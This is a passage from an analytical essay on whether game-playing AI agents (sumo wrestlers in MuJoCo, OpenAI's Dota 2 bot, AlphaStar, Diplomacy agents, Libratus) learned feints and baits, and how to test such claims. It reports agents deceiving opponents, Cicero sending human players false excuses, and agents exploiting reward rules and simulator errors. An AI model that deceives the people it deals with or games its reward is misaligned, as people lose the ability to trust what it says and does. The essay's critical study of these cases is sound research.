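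Vinyals and colleagues imposed such limits because they thought removing human constraints "changes the nature of the game". One of their experiments, which varied the limit on actions per minute rather than the delay, gives this some support. Allowing more actions made the agents weaker, possibly because they put more effort into refining their control of individual units than into learning varied strategies.

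Researchers have mostly discussed reaction time as a question of fairness between people and machines. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper on OpenAI's five-player system, treats it as the key measure of human dexterity in the game. Choi, one of AlphaStar's developers, notes in the thesis *AlphaStar* (2020) that earlier papers tended to focus on reaction times when they tried to show that an agent played fairly. Studying deception requires different measurements, and to see whether delay encourages feints, researchers could train the same agent from scratch with delays of, say, 0, 100 and 250 milliseconds, while keeping the time it needs to stop a movement the same. They could then hold the delay fixed and vary the stopping time. If the strike-or-feint example is a good guide, feints might appear quite suddenly once opponents have to guess often enough,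 rather than becoming gradually more common as the delay grows.

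## How reward alone can produce a feint

In the strike-or-feint example, both players know the payoffs and work out the best mixture in advance, whereas a learning agent learns only from its results. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is the best-known case in which such agents learned what looks like a trick.

The researchers built four contests in MuJoCo, a simulator that computes how jointed bodies move, collide and fall. In one, two players race to opposite goals, and in another, a blocker tries to stop a runner. The researchers reported attempts to fool an opponent in the other two, sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout called "Kick and Defend".

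### What the players could do and see

Each player had one of two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints or a humanoid with 17. For each powered joint, the policy's network gives an average effort, and the actual effort is a random draw from a bell curve around it. An agent has to build a movement such as a charge or a sidestep from a long series of these small, slightly random efforts, because it can't select the whole movement as a single action.

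An agent observes its own joint angles and speeds, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's relative position and joint angles. In sumo it also observes its torso's orientation, both wrestlers' distances from the edge of the ring, and the time remaining. In the shootout it observes the ball's position relative to the agent, the goal and the two posts.

This list omits the opponent's speed, which a wrestler needs to time a sidestep. The agent can work out the speed only by comparing the opponent's positions at successive steps, which takes memory. Bansal and colleagues gave the networks for sumo and the shootout a memory because networks without one had performed poorly in these two games.

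### What the rewards paid for

A wrestler won a sumo bout by knocking the other down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received +1000 and the loser −1000. In a draw, both received −1000.

The draw rule encourages agents to charge late in a bout, and an agent can learn to sidestep a charge only if its opponents charge. Suppose a bout is about to end in a draw. A reckless charge that wins one time in ten has an average reward of −800, which is better than the −1000 for a draw. If a draw scored zero, the charge would have to win more than half the time to be worth trying.

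In the shootout, the kicker received +1000 for getting the ball through a goal six units wide, and the defender received −1000. A successful defence reversed these rewards. A defender that went more than three units from the goal ended the game with a penalty of −1000. A successful defender earned an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic. The bonus for touching the ball gave the defender a reason to go to the ball instead of hoping for a miss, which may have made it easier to trick into moving the wrong way.

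An untrained humanoid would almost never win by chance, so the researchers added an exploration reward at every step early in training. With α (alpha) for its weight, the reward at each step was:

α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × result of the contest (last step only)

The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of updates, or 1000 in the shootout. At 409,600 samples a round, 500 rounds is about 205 million samples. This phase took 10–15% of training in a typical run.

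The exploration reward gave a humanoid wrestler 5 points for each time step its body was upright and −5 otherwise, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact. The kicker's exploration reward favoured moving forward, staying upright, approaching the ball and getting the ball close to the goal. Neither reward included a term for making an opponent move. If anything, they discouraged the tricks, since a wrestler lost points by standing at the edge and a kicker lost points for the effort of extra steps. The tricks are therefore unlikely to be left over from the exploration phase.

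### The sidestep and the quick steps

Bansal and colleagues describe each trick in about a sentence. In one sumo run, humanoids took a stable stance and knocked their opponents over with their heads. In another, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent "tried to fool it" by stepping out of the way at the edge of the ring. In the shootout, the kicker moved quickly left and right once it was close to the ball. The defender learned to respond to the kicker's movements and block the ball with its hands and legs.

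*When AI learns to sumo wrestle*, a Quartz article based partly on an interview with lead researcher Igor Mordatch, reports that the wrestler lured opponents to the edge and then dodged, so their momentum made them fall. Discover magazine mentions only "a last-second deke to fool a charging opponent" (a deke is a feint in ice hockey).

The paper's description fits a plain dodge, while luring would make the move a bait. Mordatch may have watched many bouts that showed luring, but the word is the reporter's, and Mordatch's quoted remark refers only to "strategies like deception". The sidestep is therefore the better supported description. The part about momentum is easier to accept, since Bansal and colleagues describe no added reaction delay.

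The kicker's quick sideways steps may simply line it up with the ball. The researchers varied the ball's position during training because kickers trained with it in one place could not cope when it was somewhere else, so the kicker might need these steps even in front of an empty goal. A feint is plausible because the defender tends to follow the kicker, but that doesn't show that the steps sent the defender the wrong way or led to more goals.

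The paper doesn't report how often either trick appeared or succeeded, so the sidestep may have appeared in most sumo runs or in just one. It does report that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines the network's initial parameters and the random choices made during training. OpenAI released the contests and the trained policies, so anyone could count the tricks in those agents. Other researchers have since studied attacks on these agents.

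### How feinting grows

The strike-or-feint game shows how a reward for success alone can push an agent towards feinting. With p again for the probability of a strike, let q be the probability that the defender commits. A strike earns 1 − 2q on average and a feint earns 1.2q − 0.2. The difference between them is the gradient, the rate at which the attacker's average payoff changes as p rises:

1.2 − 3.2q

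When the gradient is negative, the attacker gains by striking less and feinting more.

| How often the defender commits (q) | Average for a strike | Average for a feint | Gradient | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.80 | +0.88 | −1.68 | Feinting |
| 0.375 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.1 | +0.80 | −0.08 | +0.88 | Striking |

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) gives the general formula for any game with two players and two actions each. The players know the payoffs and each other's current strategy, so they can calculate the gradient exactly, whereas a policy gradient method estimates it from play.

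Suppose the attacker strikes 90% of the time and the defender commits 90% of the time. The attacker's average payoff is −0.632. Its feints average +0.88, about 1.51 above that average, and its strikes average −0.80, about 0.17 below it. The update therefore makes feints more probable and strikes less probable, regardless of why feints did better.

An attacker that never feints can't learn to feint this way. If the network uses the usual S-shaped curve to turn a score into p, the probability of striking, then the gradient for the score is the gradient for p multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.09 when the attacker strikes 90% of the time but about 0.001 when it strikes 99.9% of the time, so the pressure to feint is 90 times weaker even though a feint would work just as well. Two runs of the same training could end with different tactics because one happened to stop trying feints early.

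### Why learners chase each other

The defender also learns. Its gradient for committing is 3.2p − 1.2, so it commits more when the attacker strikes more than 37.5% of the time and less when the attacker strikes less than that. If both players adjust at once in very small steps, their strategies cycle without settling. The table follows one cycle, starting with an attacker that strikes somewhat too often.

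| Attacker strikes | Defender commits | What changes next |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 37.5% | The defender commits more |
| 37.5% | 57.5% | The attacker feints more |
| 17.5% | 37.5% | The defender waits more |
| 37.5% | 17.5% | The attacker strikes more |

After the last row the cycle begins again. On a graph of p against q, the players move in a circle around the equilibrium. The attacker's payoff rises and falls, but over a full cycle it averages 0.25, the same as at the equilibrium. Singh and colleagues proved more generally that in any game of this size, the average payoffs approach those of some equilibrium even if the strategies never converge. Their proof covers infinitely small steps and steps that shrink over time. With steps of a fixed size, the circle becomes an outward spiral. In this example, a step size of 0.1 moves the players about 5% further from the equilibrium at every update.

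The share of feints in this cycle swings between 42.5% and 82.5%. Researchers who count feints in a single saved copy of the policy may therefore find about half as many as they would have a little later. A trick that seems to have disappeared may also return once the opponent stops preparing for it.

Real agents adjust p and q only indirectly, by changing network parameters. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that cycles can persist in this case too, for two-action zero-sum games with a single mixed equilibrium and suitable starting points. The strategies then behave like a pendulum that swings forever because it loses no energy.

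One remedy is again opponent sampling, which draws opponents from earlier in training. The defender in the cycle above commits 37.5% of the time on average, so an attacker that meets defenders drawn evenly from a whole cycle has a gradient of zero and does not adapt to the latest one. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) still uses a pool of past selves for a similar reason, because an agent that trains only against its current copy faces an opponent that keeps changing.

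Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, tested rules for choosing training opponents. They used PPO to train agents on ten-round matches of rock, paper, scissors, with a memory of the last three rounds, then played 100 saved versions of each agent against one another. An agent trained only against its latest copy learned to beat its most recent version, but nearly all its versions alternated between winning and losing against older and newer ones. An agent that drew opponents from the later half of its history tended to beat those opponents, but lost to versions just too old to be included. When opponents came from the whole history, most versions beat their predecessors, though the agent still cycled through rock, paper and scissors as it explored. These comparisons rest on a single training run for each rule,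 although Hernandez and colleagues say the runs were representative.

Another remedy is to reward randomness. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the probabilities of actions spread out, and it can turn the circle into an inward spiral. Rudolph and colleagues, whose results were favourable to PPO in games with hidden information, argue that such games may need a stronger push towards randomness than researchers normally use. Bansal and colleagues used no entropy bonus, so those results may not apply to their wrestlers. The researchers did see win rates oscillate during long training as agents adapted to particular opponents. A chase would produce this pattern, but the researchers don't say which tactics were changing, or whether the sidestep was one of them.

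### Changing the reward and the opponents

The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of the training to test its effect. In one, the agents kept the exploration reward throughout training, on top of the reward for winning. The wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose exploration reward had faded out clearly beat those that kept it, with win rates averaged over 800 games at each point of comparison.

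For the humanoid, the size of the standing bonus may explain this. A body gets 5 points for each step it stays upright. With a discount factor of 0.995, staying upright forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.995) = 1000 points, the same as an immediate win, if we ignore the time limit, the distance from the centre and the small penalties. Attacking therefore risks the standing bonus for a win worth about as much.

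The result supports the claim that competition, not the exploration reward, produced most of the fighting skills. It provides little evidence about tricks, because nobody counted them in either group. Wrestlers that only stand in the middle hardly ever charge, so an opponent would rarely have a charge to sidestep. The agents also needed the exploration reward at the start, because they couldn't find the reward for winning without it. So "reward alone" describes the later part of training, when the agents could already stand and move.

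In another ablation, Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents under four rules for sampling opponents, then played the agents against one another. Each rule depends on a number δ (delta), which sets how much of the past to leave out. Zhang and colleagues call this method δ-uniform self-play. At δ = 1 the agent meets only the latest version, and at δ = 0 it may meet any version from the whole history with equal probability. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three, and the remaining bouts were draws.

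| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half of history (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both bodies. The researchers had already seen a related problem in the race between two ants, where one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. The latest-only rule did not clearly produce the most losses, however, since the humanoid trained on its whole history lost just as often and three of the four ants lost at almost the same rate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the best rule depended on the body because an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a useful opponent,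 whereas a humanoid moving at random falls over at once.

The win rates are averages over many stages of training, with 800 bouts per pairing at each stage, so chance in individual bouts has little effect on them. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the paper describes only one agent for each rule and body, and different seeds produced different behaviour.

Other experiments have found smaller differences or the opposite order. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) compared three ways of choosing opponents in another simulated sumo game: the latest version, the best one and a random past one. When the resulting agents played each other, every win rate fell between 49.3% and 50.7%. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which studied a card game, PPO agents that trained against their current policy did slightly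 better than agents that trained against earlier versions, winning, for example, 64.8% of games instead of 61.6%. The paper's explanation is that old opponents add variety but weaken the learning signal when training is short. Self-play with past opponents is a sensible precaution, but the sumo results don't show how much it helps in general.

Bansal and colleagues also trained three policies together, each playing against past and present versions of all three. They then matched the best of these against the best of three policies trained separately. The policy from the group did much better with the humanoid body and about the same with the ant. The researchers suspect that ants behaved too similarly from run to run for the extra opponents to add much.

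Varied opponents could make tricks rarer or more common. A sidestep that works only because one partner always charges earns less reward against a group whose other members hold back. But if most opponents charge, meeting more of them gives the agent more practice at sidestepping. The researchers could have learned which effect was stronger by counting sidesteps in the agents from each experiment, but they compared only results.

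Competition taught some skills that were useful without an opponent. The researchers exposed a humanoid wrestler to simulated gusts of wind, with its observations of an opponent set to zero, and compared it with a humanoid trained only to walk. Under the weakest gusts, the wrestler lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, and the walker lasted 179. Under the strongest, the wrestler lasted 123 and the walker 95. Balance helps both in a contest and in the wind, but a feint is useful only if an opponent responds to it, so evidence that competition builds physical skill doesn't show that it produces feints.

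An experimenter could test the kicker the same way, by setting its observations of the defender to zero and seeing whether it still steps left and right. If the steps continued unchanged, they would look more like footwork, or at least like a fixed habit. But the kicker never received such input in training, so a change in its movement would be harder to interpret.

### Foresight or a rewarded accident

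According to Quartz, the team didn't know whether the agent had predicted that the sidestep would help it win, or had first made the move by accident and then repeated it because it was rewarded. The researchers told the reporter that it's hard to trace how or why such learning happens, because it builds up slowly over thousands of rounds.

A feint could begin as an accident. Suppose a win is worth 1000 points and a loss −1000, and a wrestler with its back to the edge wins only 10% of the bouts in which an opponent charges at it. Its average reward in that position is −800. Then random variation in its joint movements makes it stumble sideways, and the charging opponent goes over the edge. That win is 1800 points better than expected, while a loss would have been only 200 worse. Even if such stumbles lead to a win just 20% of the time, their average reward is −600, which is still 200 better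 than expected, so training makes them more probable. Further training can then reinforce the variations that work better, until the stumble looks like a well-timed sidestep.

A bait could grow out of the sidestep in the same way. At first, backing towards the edge is a mistake, because it takes the wrestler from an even position in the middle of the ring, with an average reward of zero, to one worth −800. But if the wrestler becomes good enough at sidestepping to win 60% of the bouts in which it is charged at the edge, that position becomes worth +200. Training then favours the backward steps that lead there, provided the opponent follows and charges. The wrestler would then seem to lure its opponent, although each part of the tactic had grown from results already obtained. The opponent could remove this advantage by learning to slow down.

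These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's wrestler followed this route. But the example shows that neither the sidestep nor the luring requires foresight to get started. The network that estimated expected returns made a kind of forecast, but it only judged actions during training and did not choose the sidestep during a bout.

An accidental origin doesn't rule out planning in the finished agent. A network with memory that has met thousands of charges might learn to predict where a charger is heading and move accordingly, even if its first sidestep was a stumble. To trace how the behavior developed, an experimenter could take policies saved throughout the original run and place each one at the edge in front of the same charger. This could show whether a clumsy sideways movement came first, and whether the wrestler began backing towards the edge only after the sidestep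 had become reliable.

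## Feints and baits learned in video games

In August 2017 OpenAI's developers saw another of their agents start using a bait, and then saw what happened once its opponents learned to deal with it. The agent played a one-on-one version of Dota 2, in which each player controls a single hero and wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying an enemy tower. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each side in waves and fight where they meet. A hero earns gold by landing the killing blow, or last hit, on an enemy creep. The raze is a spell that damages a small area at a set distance in front of the hero.

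OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the bot on the day it beat the former world champion Dendi on stage at The International, a major tournament. The bot had learned by self-play, without imitating human games. OpenAI wrote that agents in this game must learn to "trick, and deceive" their opponents, but the skills it listed for its own bot were predicting where players would move, improvising in unfamiliar situations and influencing the other side's creeps.

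### The fake raze

The claim that the bot feinted comes from the press. Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* lists "raze faking" among the bot's skills, which it describes as starting the raze animation so that the enemy dodges an attack that never comes. Engadget doesn't say who saw the bot do this, and the text of OpenAI's two posts about the bot doesn't mention it. The description may have come from the video of the bot's play that accompanied the announcement.

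A raze that stops halfway may also be a real attack that the bot cancelled because the enemy had stepped out of the target area. A viewer could easily mistake this for a fake that made the enemy dodge, although the dodge came first. Researchers can check this because heroes in Dota 2 can often see an enemy that can't see them. If the bot cancels razes just as often when the enemy can't see it, most of the cancelled razes are not feints.

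The professional player Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast razes from outside the enemy's vision. OpenAI's developers traced this to a rule they hadn't known about. An enemy carrying a magic wand, an item that stores charges and later turns them into health, gains no charge from a spell it can't see. Casting from out of sight therefore denied the opponent healing, though it may also have surprised them.

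### The first-wave bait

The bait is much better documented. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how the developers tested the latest version of the bot on 9 August, three hours before a match against the professional Arteezy. The bot lost a lot of health during the first wave of creeps, so the developers suspected a fault and considered going back to an earlier version. But the bot then played superbly, and they realised that its early behaviour was baiting other bots into attacking it.

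With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, the developers made a combined player that used Monday's bot for the first wave and Wednesday's bot for the rest of the game. They finished it twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

The bot's reward counted health and last hits as well as winning, so losing health as bait immediately lowered its reward. Suppose the lost health subtracts 2 points and a win adds 10. If nothing else changes, the bait increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. But heroes recover health over time, so if the reward follows changes in health, the bot regains most of the 2 points as it heals, and a much smaller increase would be enough.

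These numbers are invented. OpenAI's post doesn't specify the size of the health reward or exactly how it worked, so it is unclear how much reward the bot was giving up. Still, the health reward alone would have discouraged the behaviour, so the advantage must have come from something later, such as more last hits or a kill.

The bait does fairly well on the four-part test for learned tricks. The developers saw other bots respond to what looked like an opening. It is less certain that this response helped the bot win, since its excellent later play could have come from other improvements. The combined player beat Arteezy 10–0 using Monday's first wave, so the bot didn't need the bait to beat a top professional. That result is little evidence of how useful the bait was against other bots, the only opponents OpenAI reported falling for it.

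The remaining condition is that the agent stops using the trick once opponents no longer respond. OpenAI reports that opponents learned a counter and the problem went away, but the problem the developers had noticed was the loss of health. If the other bots stopped attacking, the baiting bot would have kept its health even if it went on standing in the same exposed place. Finding out whether it stopped baiting would require comparing its position during the first wave before and after the counter appeared.

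People shaped the bot's training in several ways, although OpenAI's announcement describes it as having learned from scratch. They gave it a few dozen sets of items that it could buy, and they chose the extra rewards. They also separately trained the creep block, an opening manoeuvre in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. The creep block happens before the opponent appears, so it can't work by misleading anyone. The first-wave bait, by contrast, developed in play between bots, and the developers' first reaction suggests that they had not planned it.

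### How people baited the bot

Two days before the Arteezy match, the professional Pajkatt won one game out of three against the bot by baiting it. He drew it into a fight and then healed with a magic wand he had bought unusually early, along with other healing items. According to OpenAI, the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played against anyone with an early wand.

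In an invented example of such a bait, each hero deals 50 points of damage a second, and the bot has 500 points of health to the human's 400. If neither heals, the bot wins after eight seconds with 100 points left, so it is right to attack. But if the human restores 150 points during the fight, and the bot has failed to account for that healing, the bot dies after ten seconds and the human survives with 50.

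The bot had encountered only the items on the training list during self-play, so it had not learned to treat that purchase as a threat. OpenAI added Pajkatt's set of items to the list. Self-play can teach an agent to resist a bait only if its training opponents can set it, and here people had restricted what those opponents could do.

OpenAI then let visitors to The International try to beat the bot any way they liked. They played more than 1000 games, and the successful methods fell into three groups. Some players bought items that made them faster than the bot at the start of the game and used the speed to get an early kill. Some very skilled players hit it with three to five razes in quick succession. Others used creep pulling, luring the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared.

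In creep pulling, the player goes behind the bot's outer defences and gets each new wave of creeps to give chase. Eventually dozens of creeps are following the player around the map, and the bot's undefended tower falls. The creeps, which follow fixed rules about whom to chase, take the bait. The bot failed because it couldn't handle a situation so unlike its training games. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1000 games ended this way.

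A player known as SirActionSlacks tried unsuccessfully to distract the bot with couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes. An unfamiliar distraction can fail because the agent has no habit for it to trigger. Pajkatt's bait, by contrast, relied on the bot's normally sound habit of attacking when it judged that it would win.

### AlphaStar's alleged feint

Discussions of AI deception cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, as an agent that learned to feint. In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies, and the "fog of war" hides whatever their own units can't see. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) says that AlphaStar exploited this fog by pretending to move troops in one direction while planning to attack elsewhere. According to the paper, AlphaStar's game data show it sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there.

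Park and colleagues cite only one source for the feint, Kelsey Piper's news article *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), published by Vox. It covers DeepMind's public demonstration of 24 January 2019. Park and colleagues do not identify a game or a moment in which the feint took place.

They also say that such deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players. That figure comes from Vinyals and colleagues, whose agents were trained in a new 44-day run and played online months after the demonstration. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but it did not play all of them. Even if an agent in the demonstration did feint, this is no evidence that feints contributed to the later agents' rating.

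DeepMind's own accounts offer little support. The blog post that accompanied the demonstration, by Choi and the rest of the AlphaStar team, describes many tactics but no feint. Early in training, the agents favoured risky rushes, which they later abandoned. They then learned to sacrifice two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. This tactic doesn't depend on deceiving the opponent, who is hurt by losing workers either way. The main text of Vinyals and colleagues' paper doesn't mention feints either.

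Researchers could use replays to settle whether AlphaStar feinted. DeepMind released replays of all 11 games that AlphaStar played against two professionals in December 2018 and January 2019, and Vinyals and colleagues released replays of its online games. Researchers could look for cases where AlphaStar showed part of its army in one place, the opponent moved to defend it, and the main attack came somewhere else. They would also have to rule out an ordinary change of plan, which is hard to do from a recording but easier if they can replay the position with the agent itself.

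Even if the replays show a feint, AlphaStar may not have learned it from reward alone. It first learned by imitating human games, which may well include feints. During reinforcement learning, Vinyals and colleagues then penalised it whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitating policy, and in some games they rewarded it for following a human player's strategy. In a simplified version of their set-up, an agent that used no human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, while the agent with all the human data reached 1540. Dota 2's first-wave bait is better evidence of an emergent trick, because OpenAI's bot did not learn from human games.

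### MaNa's raids

The clearest diversion in the AlphaStar matches came from a human, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaStar in December 2018. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft fan site, explains that he and his teammate TLO had faced several different agents, which made it hard to learn any one agent's habits. After the match, MaNa said he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

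During the January broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against a new AlphaStar agent, and won. AlphaStar had built a massive army and was marching on his base. According to The Escapist, MaNa then flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. They could do some damage but posed no serious threat, so AlphaStar could have continued its attack. Instead, it marched its whole army home, and it did the same each time he raided.

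The raiding player loses very little in a raid like this. In a hypothetical game where the march between the two bases takes 40 seconds, an opposing army that turns back just short of its target loses 80 seconds, 40 going home and 40 returning. The raiders can leave as soon as the army gets home. Three raids would delay the opponent's attack by four minutes, which gives the raiding player time to build an army.

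The raid resembles a feint because it drew AlphaStar's army away from where it was needed. But MaNa did not need to disguise it. AlphaStar's error was to send far too many units against a small attack on a base. A smaller defending force would have removed most of the raid's benefit to MaNa, even if AlphaStar had no idea what he would do next.

A commenter on the fan-site report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that AlphaStar's problem was that it responded to the raids "perfectly consistently". Like the attackers in Littman's grid football that always took the same route, AlphaStar had a fixed response that an opponent could discover and exploit. A human who had twice brought the army home unnecessarily would probably leave a few defenders there the third time.

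The defeat doesn't show that all AlphaStar agents had this weakness. The exhibition agent was a prototype with seven days of training, compared with 14 for the agents that had beaten MaNa. It also had to move a camera around the map as humans do, whereas the earlier agents could observe all visible units at once. The AlphaStar team reported that agents with the camera were almost as strong as those without it in internal tests. But a rating from games against other agents may not reveal a weakness that those agents never exploit.

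For the later version, Vinyals and colleagues trained opponents called exploiters to look for such weaknesses. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for faults shared by the whole population of agents. In the simplified set-up, adding both kinds raised the main agents' rating, which measures overall strength rather than resistance to diversions, from 1540 to 1824. AlphaStar played its online games under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how well people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. MaNa's success suggests that repetition matters, since he found the weakness within one game and used it several times.

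### Opponents that follow a script

Baits are common in fighting games. In whiff punishing, for example, a player stays just out of reach so that an attack misses, then strikes before the opponent can recover. The Smash Bros. agents that let the built-in opponent knock itself out at the edge of the stage found a similar tactic, but they didn't have to strike.

The developers of DIAMBRA Arena, a software package for training agents on fighting games, say their agent also tricked a scripted opponent by pacing back and forth until time ran out. According to the project's Reddit account, DIAMBRA_AIArena, nobody had specifically rewarded this, but the agent discovered that the moves tricked the script and that letting the clock run down led to a higher total reward.

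A commenter asked whether the agent could have achieved the same result by standing still. DIAMBRA_AIArena replied that the opponent chases and kills a motionless agent, as the developers had seen in routine software tests. So the pacing probably did affect the opponent. The comparison is imperfect because the motionless agent does nothing from the start of the fight, whereas the trained agent may begin pacing only once it is ahead. A fairer test would be to save the game when the pacing begins and have the agent stand still from there.

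Whether the pacing was a feint depends on why it worked against the script. The script may advance on an opponent that stands still and back away to block when the opponent steps forward. An agent that kept stepping forward and back would then make it retreat and advance until the clock ran out. Each forward step would be a simple feint, because it would work by looking like the start of an attack. Alternatively, the script may attack only at certain distances, which the pacing happens to avoid. In that case, the agent found a gap in the script's rules without creating a false appearance. It is unclear from the comments which of these happened.

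A scripted opponent also can't learn, so a trick that works once can keep working until a programmer rewrites the script. The DIAMBRA agent faced an opponent of this kind, whereas the Dota 2 bots that fell for the first-wave bait later countered it. The DIAMBRA agent's developers suggest that game designers could use such agents to find loopholes.

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. It appeared to control its enemies because it was exploiting errors in the network's predictions, so the same policy would fail in the real game.

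The reward can also produce behaviour that looks like a tactic. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team rewarded groups of StarCraft II agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recharged. The agents let the shields recover instead of finishing these units off, then attacked again and collected the reward each time. A viewer who saw only the pause might suspect a trap. The Dota 2 bait is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI's bot was giving up something that counted towards its reward.

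### First-hand accounts from other games

In Dharna and colleagues' collection, the most detailed account of a misleading move concerns Diplomacy, a board game about war between European powers. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Meta's agent Diplodocus played Gunboat Diplomacy, a variant in which players may not talk, so they have to judge one another's intentions from the movements of armies and fleets.

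Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop another of Meta's Diplomacy agents, recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home territories, which players normally regard as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which Zijlstra took as a peaceful sign, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his in holding their positions. He saw no tactical purpose in these orders and read them as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

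The support orders look like a feint by the definitions used for fencing and wrestling. They resembled the start of an alliance, Zijlstra responded to that appearance, and an attack followed. Reaction time played no part, but Zijlstra was committed once he had moved his defences, because he couldn't bring them back before the next set of orders took effect. Each support order also meant giving up anything else the supporting unit could have done that turn.

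Diplodocus may still not have been planning an attack when it gave those orders. It may have chosen the move that seemed best each turn, cooperating while Austria was well defended and attacking once it was not. An experimenter could test this by replaying the game from the first support order against an Austria that always stays well defended. If Diplodocus kept cooperating, that would suggest the original attack was a response to an opening. The cooperation could still have been bait, though, because an agent can learn that friendly moves tend to produce openings. Meta also used human play to train Diplodocus, so it may have learned the signals from people.

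Cicero, the agent Zijlstra helped develop, played the full game and negotiated in ordinary language. Its developers had trained it to send messages that matched its plans. When it planned something a player would dislike, it generated honest messages about the plan, but a filter rejected all of them as bad for its position, so Cicero sent nothing. On the following turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, probably because people say this in the games it learned from. Zijlstra reports that players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. The filter and the imitation of human messages had together produced a false excuse, although neither had anything to do with lying.

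Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview with Noam Brown, who led the development of the poker program Libratus. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017. It often made overbets, which are bets much larger than the pot, sometimes betting around $10,000 to win only $100 or $200. Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes about whether to call.

A simplified calculation shows why these bets are so awkward to face. Suppose the bettor's hand is either unbeatable or worthless, the pot is p and the bet is b. A player who calls risks b to win p + b, so calling breaks even when the share of bluffs among such bets is:

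b / (p + 2b)

When a player bets $100 into a pot of $100, up to one in three of those bets can be bluffs before calling becomes profitable. For a bet of $10,000 into a pot of $200, the limit is 49.5%. The caller can see the size of the bet and may know exactly how often the bettor bluffs, but, as in the strike-or-feint example, this doesn't reveal whether a particular bet is a bluff. The professionals lost to Libratus even though they received a record at the end of each day of the match of every hand it had held, including those it had never had to show.

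## Simulated fighters and robots: feints built in and feints that arose

A clip of a simulated boxer faking a punch looks the same whether the boxer learned the fake in training or a programmer wrote it. Judging the fake's origin requires knowing how much of the boxer's behavior the designers left to training.

| What the designers supplied | What training could still decide |
|---|---|
| A script for the trick | Nothing |
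| A template for the trick | When to use it and what to do next |
| Recordings of people fighting | Which recorded movements to use, and in what order |
| A reward for the trick | How to perform it |
| Only a reward for winning | Whether to use a trick at all |

Many systems combine several of these. A feint is emergent only if no rule, demonstration or reward term specified it. Calling a feint emergent therefore requires a complete published reward function and evidence that the agent never learned from examples of the feint. A mention of "small bonuses" isn't enough, because one of them might have rewarded the agent for making the opponent move.

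A single training run can show that training is able to produce a trick, but estimating how often it does so takes repeated runs. Ruling a trick out takes even more, because a trick that appears in a quarter of all runs would still be missing from ten runs in a row about 6% of the time.

### Feints cut from punches

Liu and Peng divide a boxer's punch into stretch-out, reward and retract phases. The arm passes through much the same positions on its way back as on its way out, in reverse order, and they use this symmetry to create feints. One of their templates plays the first part of the stretch-out phase and then reverses it, so the fist starts towards the opponent and returns before reaching them. Another builds a similar movement from the end of the retract phase. A third finds two moments in a punch when the body is in nearly the same position and removes everything between them, including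 the hit.

The feint has to end in a posture from which the real attack can begin. A feint that finishes with the left foot forward can't lead straight into a punch that starts with the right foot forward. The program therefore chooses the real attack first and searches backwards for a feint that fits.

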